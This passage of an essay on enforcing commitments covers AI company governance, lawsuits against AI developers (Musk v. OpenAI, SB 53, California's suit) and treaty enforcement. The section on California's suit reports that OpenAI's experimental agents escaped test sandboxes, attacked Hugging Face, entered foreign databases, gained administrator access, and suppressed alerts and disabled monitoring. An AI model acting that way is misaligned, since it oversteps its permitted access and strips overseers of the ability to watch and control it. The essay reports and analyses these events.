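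The groups also have to agree on what counts as a breach. A may regard the seizure of B's property as a lawful tax. Suppose B is ready to resist, and A will see a breach and join in with probability π. B gains by resisting if 7π + 4(1 − π) is at least 5, that is, if π is at least one third. The ruler expects 4(1 − π) from seizing the property and 2 from keeping his word, so he holds back only if π is at least one half. A written list of forbidden acts can raise π without making either group stronger. After 1688 the Declaration of Rights did this by setting out the kinds of conduct that would justify removing a king.

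James II's fall fits the model fairly well. In the early 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of many towns to exclude the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep James from inheriting the throne. Those towns returned 104 members of Parliament in the middle of the decade, and only one was a Whig. The Tories, who had defended James's right to succeed, accepted the new charters. James then turned on them by favouring Catholics and attacking the privileges of the Anglican Church, and he lost supporters in both parties.

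Koyama traced 66 Tories who sat in James's Parliament of 1685. In the Revolution, 22 of them actively supported his removal, 18 opposed it and 26 left no recorded position. Of the 36 Whigs in the same Parliament, 15 supported it and one opposed it. A small majority of the Tories with a known view therefore deserted the king they had once protected. The Tory split may have been enough to deny James a reliable following, but English resistance alone did not remove him. James had more than 30,000 soldiers by November 1688, and William brought an army.

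### The checks inside an AI company

The managers of an AI company can also break a promise to one group in a way that benefits another. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control very advanced AI. *Fortune* reported the following year that the team had never received that share. Other teams can use computing power that does not go to safety research, so their members had little reason to object. The safety team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

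Companies have tried several ways of dividing power.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can block | Who can remove or overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent, as at OpenAI in 2023 | Its existing directors | Any decision of the company, if necessary by dismissing the chief executive | Formally, only its own directors |
| Board of a public benefit corporation | Stockholders, unless the company's charter gives seats to someone else | Decisions that need the board's approval | Whoever elects the directors |
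| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who elect their successors | Nothing directly, but it can elect and remove directors | A large supermajority of stockholders can change its powers |
| Board safety committee | The board | Whatever the board lets it block, such as the release of a model | The board |
| Organised employees | Nobody, since they organise themselves | Work that the company cannot do without them | Managers can dismiss them |

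A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who give up some profit to keep a safety promise, but it does not force them to keep it. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance these interests. A majority of stockholders can vote to turn the company into an ordinary corporation.

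Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give some power to people who own no shares in the company. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the trustees serve one-year terms and would eventually be able to elect a majority of the board. The Trust chose the software executive Jay Kreps as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025.

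The Trust's main weakness is that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change its terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not specify the threshold when it announced the Trust. It called the provision a safeguard in case the experiment failed, which is reasonable for an untested design. But investors are most likely to want to change the terms when the trustees are costing them a great deal of money. North and Weingast argue more generally that a rule's effects depend heavily on how easily the ruler can revise it.

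Electing directors is also a slow way to stop a particular decision. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but did not need the Trust's agreement. The Trust therefore had no veto in February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. If the trustees had objected, they could only have tried to persuade the directors or replaced those they had the power to remove.

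A board safety committee can act faster because it can look at one model before release. It is also easier to dissolve or fill with allies. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the committee would review. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The White House Accord also calls for an independent board committee but does not give it the power to stop anything.

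### Employees as an internal check

Employees have leverage that outsiders lack, because an AI company can't train or release a model without them. In *The political power of civil society*, Desierto and Koyama distinguish political insiders, who weaken a ruler directly when they defect, from ordinary citizens, whose discontent works only indirectly, by making insiders more likely to defect. They find that groups that include both are the most effective. Users who complain about an AI company are like the ordinary citizens, and they will probably achieve more if some of its engineers belong to the same group.

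An engineer who refuses to take part in a breach has to guess what his colleagues will do. Dragu and Polborn (2013) study this problem in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, which looks at government administrators ordered to violate people's rights. They argue that well-known laws help because each administrator knows that the others also recognise the order as illegitimate, and can expect some of them to refuse.

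Suppose taking part in a breach harms the engineer by 5 units, through guilt and legal risk, whatever his colleagues do. If he refuses and too few others join him, he loses his job, which is a loss of 50. If enough join him, he loses nothing. He refuses only if he thinks the chance that enough will join him is at least 90%, because at 90% his expected loss from refusing is 50 × 0.1 = 5, the same as from taking part. Severance pay that cut the loss to 25 would lower this threshold to 80%. If the law made him personally liable, raising the harm from taking part to 20, the threshold would fall to 60% without severance pay. A clear rule, such as a fixed length for a safety test, can raise the chance that enough others will join him, since every engineer can recognise a breach.

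Google's employees showed in 2018 that refusal can work. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, and the employees had no formal power to prevent the change.

A company can also make it expensive for employees to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to cancel shares they already owned if they refused. For many, those shares were worth far more than a year's salary. OpenAI stopped after journalists reported the practice.

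### The attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's dispute of November 2023 tested how much a board's formal power matters when the rest of the company opposes it. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and neither investors nor employees could vote on its members. On 17 November, four of its six directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public no examples.

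The other groups soon acted together against the board. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and on 20 November Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal as a director.

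The board still had all the legal powers it had held on 17 November, but using them might have left it in charge of a company with no staff. Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and Altman rejoined it in March 2024.

In Weingast's terms, the directors resisted alone. The employees had a financial reason to side with Altman, because his dismissal put at risk a planned sale of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. They also had no way to judge whether he had broken any rule. Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that he had prepared a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the independent directors, but the employees did not see it during those five days. If the board had published its evidence and named the rule at issue, it might have divided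 the staff, though the share sale would still have given many of them a reason to support Altman.

The case provides only limited evidence about safety commitments, because the dispute may not have been about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review it. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the old board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. The company under review wrote that summary, but the old board did not mention a safety breach in its own statement either. Nobody has yet seen how employees would respond if a board dismissed a chief executive for breaking a specific, published safety promise.

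The dispute does show how much power employees have. They reversed the decision of a board with final legal authority in under a week, because they could all leave together and had somewhere else to work. The same threat could restrain a chief executive, but it would be harder to organise, because employees would be risking their shares to protect outsiders, whereas in 2023 they were protecting their leader and their own wealth.

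### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It changed the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring on 28 October. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

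The Foundation has special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors, and these rights do not depend on the size of its stake. On questions of safety or security, the terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general require those directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests.

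The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards and stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings, and the company must give him the information its directors receive. OpenAI also has to notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

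These terms correct one fault of the 2023 structure by specifying which body can block which decision. Employees also have less reason to leave when a committee delays one model than when a board dismisses their chief executive without explanation.

Overlapping membership weakens the division of power between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation considered removing the company's directors for breaking a promise, most of its members would be deciding whether to remove themselves. The agreement gives OpenAI one year to have at least two Foundation directors, one of them the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Meeting that minimum would still leave a majority of Foundation directors with seats on both boards. The Foundation also owns company shares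 worth many billions of dollars, so a decision that lowers the company's value reduces the money the Foundation has for its charitable work.

As of early October 2026, the Foundation does not appear to have publicly removed a director for breaking a safety commitment, and no published decision appears to show the committee stopping a release over the managers' objections. The committee may still have had an effect, because managers may delay a model they expect it to refuse. If OpenAI published each of the committee's decisions, with the rule applied and the managers' response, employees and the attorneys general could tell when the company had overridden the committee.

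## Taking an AI developer to court or to a regulator

If a developer's directors and employees don't correct a broken promise, the people who relied on it can go to a court or a regulator. A judge can order a company to open its records and change how it works, which no boycott or critical report can do. But a court will hear a claim only if it has a recognised legal basis, comes from someone entitled to bring it and is filed before the deadline. Despite his wealth, Elon Musk lost the central part of his case against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

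### Choosing a promise and a legal basis

A developer makes promises in its founding documents, safety framework, advertising and contracts, and sometimes in an agreement with a state. One event can break several of these promises. Suppose a developer says publicly that its staff watch every test of an experimental model, but one weekend nobody is watching when the model breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital can sue over the damage without relying on any promise. A customer who chose the developer for its safety claims has a separate complaint, and so does a state whose law requires developers to follow their own safety rules.

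The table compares five legal bases under the law of California, where several of the main suits are under way. It simplifies the time limits, which may start later if the claimant could not have known about the breach.

| Legal basis | Who can sue | Usual time limit | What they must prove | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A party, or someone the parties meant to benefit | Four years if written, two if oral | Definite terms and a breach | Damages |
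| Charitable trust | The attorney general, directors and a few others with a special interest | Ten years for the attorney general, less for others | That assets meant for a charitable purpose went elsewhere | Return of the assets, removal of those responsible |
| Consumer deception | Public prosecutors, or anyone who lost money or property | Four years | A statement likely to mislead the public | Court order and refunds, plus penalties if a prosecutor sues |
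| Public nuisance | Public bodies, or someone with a special injury | Generally none for the state while the nuisance lasts | Serious and unreasonable interference with a public right | Order to remove the hazard |
| Breach of SB 53 | Only the attorney general | Probably one year | Failure to follow the framework, report an incident or speak truthfully about risk | Civil penalty |

Contract law is useful to a business customer whose agreement with the developer includes the promise to watch every test. It does little for the public, which has no contract with the developer. A voluntary pledge such as the White House Accord does not create one. Charitable trust law can be used against OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, but not against Google or Meta.

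A deception claim does not depend on whether the developer meant to bind itself. If a developer says that staff watch every test and they do not, the statement is false. Promises about the future are harder to challenge as deceptive. Anthropic announced the change when it dropped its pledge to pause, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that the pledge was misleading when Anthropic made it.

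A plaintiff can sue for nuisance without showing that the developer broke a promise, but courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. Several California counties and cities used it against paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the companies eventually paid $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law does not cover the marketing of a lawful product. A model that escapes from a test and enters other people's computers is arguably more like smoke drifting from a factory than like lead paint or opioids, which would help a plaintiff.

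### Who has standing

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have been able to sue under it only if they lost money or property because of the practice, so someone who merely read a false safety claim cannot sue. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if the practice made it divert staff time or money from its other work, as long as it did not do so merely to prepare the lawsuit.

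Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, in a San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November, seeks an order against all five. The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from planned work to address the dangers of the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They also treat the companies' practices as a public nuisance and want the court to bar further development of the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

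Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies themselves. They cite Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November, in which the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is a warning rather than a promise, so the suit does not depend on any company having broken its word. The judge would have to find a whole industry's practices unlawful and then halt them, perhaps for years. A court would probably be more willing to order one company to carry out the monitoring it had advertised.

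Private plaintiffs have another way to bring claims about charities, because California's attorney general can let them sue in his name. They supply the lawyers and the effort, but they need his agreement. This reverses the arrangement in Iceland, where a weak victim handed his claim to a strong neighbour.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million through an intermediary and left its board in 2018, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. He first sued in a California court in February 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement" to develop AI for the benefit of humanity rather than private profit. OpenAI replied that no such agreement existed. Musk withdrew the suit that June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

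No single signed contract contained the promise Musk described, so he relied on emails, conversations and OpenAI's founding documents. Charitable trust law gave him another basis for his case, because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation dedicated its property to charitable purposes and he could argue that his donations came with that condition. His *First Amended Complaint* (2024) described OpenAI as an independent charity committed to safety and transparency. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) made at least 21 claims, including breach of charitable trust, unfair competition, false advertising and racketeering.

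Standing was a problem from the start, because enforcing a charity's purpose is mainly the attorney general's job. Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join as a plaintiff. Bonta had not agreed by November 2024, so Musk named him as a defendant under a rule for necessary parties who will not join. Bonta's office later declined to support the suit, and Musk went to trial without the state.

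Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure. In January 2026 his lawyers estimated that OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongly gained between $79 billion and $134 billion. Before the trial he reportedly asked that any award go to OpenAI's nonprofit and that Altman and Brockman lose their positions.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case, the jurors first had to decide whether the time limit barred his claim of breach of charitable trust, and then whether it barred his claim of unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had profited unfairly at his expense. If they answered yes, they were to skip the questions on whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. The verdict was only advisory, because a judge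 decides claims of this kind, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers formally adopted it on 20 May.

The cut-off dates were August 2021 for breach of trust, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for Microsoft's alleged help with the breach. The first two correspond to limits of three and two years counted back from August 2024. The third corresponds to a limit of three years counted back from November 2024, when Musk added Microsoft to the case. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk had posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He maintained that the decisive breach came later, and after the verdict he wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it".

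When a company abandons a promise in stages, people who rely on it may miss the deadline to sue if they wait for clear proof. But if they sue at the first sign, the company can answer that it still has a nonprofit in charge and has harmed nobody. A founder with lawyers could have protected himself in 2019 by asking OpenAI to agree in writing to suspend the deadline while they discussed the new structure. If OpenAI had refused, he would have known he had to sue soon.

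Time limits are also justified, because people come to rely on the arrangement being challenged. OpenAI raised billions of dollars and hired thousands of people under its new structure. If a court had undone that structure five years later, it would have harmed many who had broken no promise. A litigation funder could have paid for Musk's case if he had been poor, but a late claim would still have been too late.

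The verdict therefore stops Musk from recovering on these claims unless he wins on appeal. It does not decide whether OpenAI's founders made an enforceable promise, whether the company broke it, or how far a charity may turn itself into a business. It also does not prevent the attorney general from bringing his own claim. If a court dated the breach to March 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm, his ten-year limit for suing would end in March 2029.

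Musk promised to appeal. A party normally can't appeal until the court has decided every claim, so on 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August, according to Mondaq, she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal. IBTimes Australia also reports an appeal by xAI over trade secrets, but that is a different case. The claims still before Gonzalez Rogers are mostly about competition. In June she expressed doubts about them because competition in AI is so fierce, and in July she appointed a mediator.

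### SB 53 and GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 removes one of Musk's difficulties, because a plaintiff does not have to prove that an agreement existed. But only the attorney general can sue over a violation, so a customer, rival or watchdog that finds one can only report it.

The law lets employees sue only over retaliation. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific, substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can order the company to stop retaliating and pay her legal fees. The court does not have to decide whether the company broke its framework, though the trial may bring out evidence that helps the attorney general.

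The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, brought an early public test of SB 53. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as its first model to reach "High" capability in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law. It said OpenAI's framework required any model at that level to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

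OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. OpenAI had not found this ability in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts agreed. The Midas Project answered that the framework contained no such condition. Critics also pointed out that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

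The dispute depends mostly on the framework's wording. If the framework requires the safeguards at "High" and OpenAI did not apply them, OpenAI broke the framework, however sensible its reasons. If the condition about autonomy was part of the framework all along, the question is whether the tests were good enough. SB 53's good-faith exemption would not clearly help OpenAI, because it covers statements about risk and not a failure to follow the framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. The same approach would suit safety frameworks, since developers could otherwise choose the most convenient meaning after releasing a model.

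California's attorney general appears to have taken no public action on this allegation as of mid-November 2026. His office may be investigating, may have accepted OpenAI's reading, or may have decided that a penalty of at most $1 million per violation did not justify the work. SB 53 does not appear to set its own deadline for suing, and California's general deadline for suits over penalties owed to the state is one year. If that deadline applies, the time to sue over the release will run out in early February 2027.

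### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. OpenAI had repeatedly said that it monitored them robustly and tested them in sandboxes, secure environments strong enough to keep them from causing damage outside. The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections from experimental models, broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

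Beyond the Hugging Face failure, the state alleges that agents entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

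Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI's way of developing and testing its models is a public nuisance, because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. He wants court orders, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total. If each misled customer counted as one, the sum could reach billions, so the parties will probably fight over how to count violations.

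OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to "single out" the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. These points could help against the nuisance claim, since a judge may hesitate to call a practice unreasonable if the whole industry shares the difficulty and the company is correcting it. They help less against the deception claim, because if OpenAI said its tests were secure and they were not, similar failures at other companies do not make its statement true.

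The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

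Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's disclosures. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cited this in the complaint. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. A court or legislature could counter this by reducing penalties for incidents a company reports promptly and increasing them for incidents it conceals.

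The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute for the state's two claims, neither of which is brought directly under SB 53. The $2,500 penalty comes from the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 could still matter, because a business practice that violates another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, and the allegation about internal policies is close to SB 53's duty to follow a framework. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they let him ask the court to make the company give up profits and to issue broad orders. SB 53 also requires companies to report a loss of control as a critical safety incident mainly when it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently caused neither.

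Bonta might also have relied on the terms he negotiated with OpenAI in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing *Politico*, describes them as a binding agreement that includes security commitments. To bring a claim under that agreement, he would have to show that OpenAI broke a particular term, but not that anyone was misled.

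By 17 November OpenAI had responded only through its spokesperson. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, and OpenAI will probably ask the judge to dismiss at least the nuisance claim. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead to better monitoring or a fuller account of what happened. The account could come from discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Myrow adds that this will happen only if the parties don't settle before trial.

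### The Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Myrow says the inquiry followed the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The FTC had already opened an investigation into ChatGPT in 2023, which appears to have produced no public result more than three years later.

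FTC cases against companies usually end in a settlement with an order that lasts 20 years. The company typically admits nothing but agrees to stop the practice, keep records and, in privacy and security cases, pay for regular outside assessments. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the main power the agency had used to obtain refunds. Once a company breaks an order, however, the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook's $5 billion settlement was for breaking such an order. A first case therefore mainly turns a vague public promise into a clause with dates, records and a penalty.

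The FTC has sometimes gone further, as in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. An order to delete a frontier model would cost its developer far more than most fines, but the FTC would need to connect the model to the deception. That was easy with Everalbum, which had misused the training data, but it would be harder with a developer that had only exaggerated its monitoring.

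The European Commission has more direct powers over developers of general-purpose AI models. It does not have to persuade a judge that someone lost money or that a contract existed, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce its powers with fines. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can test the model and ask for access to its source code.

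Outsiders cannot force the Commission to request information from a developer, though they can prompt it to. A company that builds products on the developer's model can submit a formal complaint, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a serious risk. An ordinary watchdog can write to the Commission, which may ignore it. An information request may also be only the start of a long process. The Commission sent one to X, Musk's social network, in October 2023 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and fined it €120 million in December 2025. The fine was partly for misleading users with paid verification badges, which is easier to prove than a failure to control an AI system.

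### What watchdogs can do without a right to sue

The Midas Project had no subpoena and could not sue under SB 53. It compared two public documents, OpenAI's framework and its report on the model, and identified a commitment that OpenAI seemed to have broken. A government lawyer with hundreds of other cases might never have noticed it. The group also got OpenAI to state its interpretation publicly, so the company will find it harder to offer a different one later.

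Other groups have tried to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit purpose in the same way. After civic organisations petitioned California's attorney general in 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to him that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" and that the company's nonprofit would continue to control the business. He could then judge the final restructuring against that specific assurance.

A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI later asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with the company. A member quoted by the Economic Security Project argued that evidence from a lawsuit and OpenAI's approaching share offering made this urgent. In a letter reported by ArcaMax, the coalition alleged that Altman, Brockman and two other OpenAI insiders held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI, and cited the section of California law on self-dealing that it thought applied. The allegation is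 unproved, but a complaint that supplies the facts, the rule and the documents saves a public enforcer much of the initial work.

Watchdogs can also face legal demands from the companies they criticise. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating them, which is a legitimate question if a rival may be behind a campaign. The Midas Project said it had no connection with Musk, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers had turned the group down because of the subpoena. A company with a large legal department can burden a critic in this way without winning anything in court.

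A small group therefore does best to send the same documented complaint to several enforcers and publish it. It should also ask for something a public lawyer can easily grant, such as an order to preserve records. If it has found an employee with evidence, it should put that person in touch with a lawyer before publishing anything, because SB 53 protects only some employees.

### Political choice

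A public enforcer may have financial reasons to leave a developer alone. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it connected to Anthropic and OpenAI. This helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, so dependence on an industry does not rule out enforcement. But he acted after an attack that made news around the world, and a breach that gets little publicity, like the one the Midas Project alleged, creates far less pressure to sue.

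The enforcer's freedom to choose whether to sue also weakens deterrence. The 30% chance of a sanction in the earlier example applies only if the enforcer always sues. If it sues in only a third of cases, the chance falls to 10%, and the penalty needed to deter a breach worth $100 million to the developer rises from $333 million to $1 billion.

A commitment is more likely to be enforced when more than one party can enforce it. If three states could each sue, and each independently did so a third of the time, at least one would sue in 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of cases. Attorneys general watch one another, so their decisions are not fully independent, but several have acted against OpenAI. Alabama issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Fifteen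 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Florida sued in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally as a defendant. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, also over harm to users, and want a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

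An enforcer can also reverse itself after winning. In 2024 the FTC obtained a 20-year order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, citing the Trump administration's policy on AI. A court judgment is harder for new officials to undo than an agency's own order, so states have a reason to seek one even when a settlement would be quicker.

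### Federal preemption

Preemption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could override state laws directly, but a president cannot repeal them by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

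Developers have a reasonable argument for a single national rule. A company that trains one model for the whole country could face an order from Florida on outside oversight, one from California on monitoring and others on self-improvement, and might be unable to satisfy them all. Pusateri has said OpenAI wants policies for the entire industry and "not just one company".

A national rule would leave the public worse protected if it cancelled the states' right to sue without replacing it. The FTC would then be the main federal enforcer of safety promises, and its decision not to act would be final. Congress could avoid this by setting one national standard and letting state attorneys general enforce it, as it has done for children's online privacy.

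A suit's legal basis affects how vulnerable it is to a federal law against state AI regulation. Such a law would most clearly threaten SB 53, which applies only to AI developers. Earlier proposals in Congress exempted laws that apply to businesses in general, as California's deception and nuisance laws do. If Bonta's suit succeeds on those claims, it may survive a federal law that overrides SB 53. Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 and say they want to regulate AI, so a new federal law could also give states more rules to enforce.

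### Delay

California counties and cities began their case over lead paint in 2000 and settled it in 2019. An AI developer could replace its models dozens of times in 19 years, so an order about testing one model would soon be out of date. A suit over a safety promise should therefore ask for duties that remain useful as models change, such as monitoring every test with internet access and letting an outsider inspect the logs.

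A plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that prevents the defendant from changing the situation before trial. The plaintiff has to show a good chance of winning and a harm that money cannot repair. Musk asked for one to stop OpenAI's restructuring, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because he had not shown he was likely enough to win. She offered an early trial instead. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, about seven months before the verdict, so even if Musk had won, he would have had to ask her to undo the restructuring of a company that already had new shareholders.

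Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without oversight was still pending in mid-November 2026, two months after the state made it. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for its own reasons and said it would resume once it had additional safeguards. If it resumes before the judge rules, OpenAI will have decided for itself whether the safeguards are good enough.

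## Holding a powerful state to an agreement

If OpenAI loses in court and refuses to pay, California can seize its money, but nobody can do the same to the United States or China. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but both countries are permanent members and can veto them. An agreement with such a state lasts only while the state expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Other governments, lenders or people inside the state have to impose that loss.

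### Enforcement without a world executive

A state that suffers a breach can stop keeping its own side of the agreement. This reciprocity protects diplomats fairly well, because a government that arrests foreign diplomats puts its own at risk. It does little for a small state if the large one can easily do without what the small state promised. The injured state can also retaliate by withdrawing something else, such as low tariffs. A breach can also damage a state's reputation, and outsiders may then refuse to deal with it or ask it for better terms.

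International courts can decide whether a state broke an agreement, but generally only if the state has accepted their jurisdiction, and they have no officers to enforce their judgments. Much like an Icelandic farmer who had won a verdict, the winner still has to find the force to carry out the judgment.

*Efficient Breach of International Agreements* (Morrison, 1994) gives several reasons why states break treaties. A state may already have received its benefits. Once foreign investors have built a copper mine, for example, the host country has less reason to keep its promise not to seize it. A state may also threaten a breach to get better terms, or the treaty's benefits may fall below the cost of performing it. If the benefits fall from $10 billion to $5 billion while performance still costs $7 billion, the state saves $2 billion by leaving.

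In a private contract, a party can charge in advance for the risk of a breach. If it has a 50% chance of losing 40, it can ask for an extra 20. Morrison points out that states rarely pay one another for such risks, and that no one is likely to force them to pay damages later. They rely instead on collateral, economic hostages and trade retaliation, or arrange for both sides to perform at the same time. A small state that would otherwise have to perform first can divide the exchange into stages, so it never has much at risk.

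### When sanctions weaken cooperation

In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan argue that stronger sanctions are not always better, because courts, arbitrators and other outside enforcers can crowd out cooperation that the parties would have offered anyway. The best form of enforcement therefore depends on the agreement's purpose and context, and in many cases it would limit or exclude coercion.

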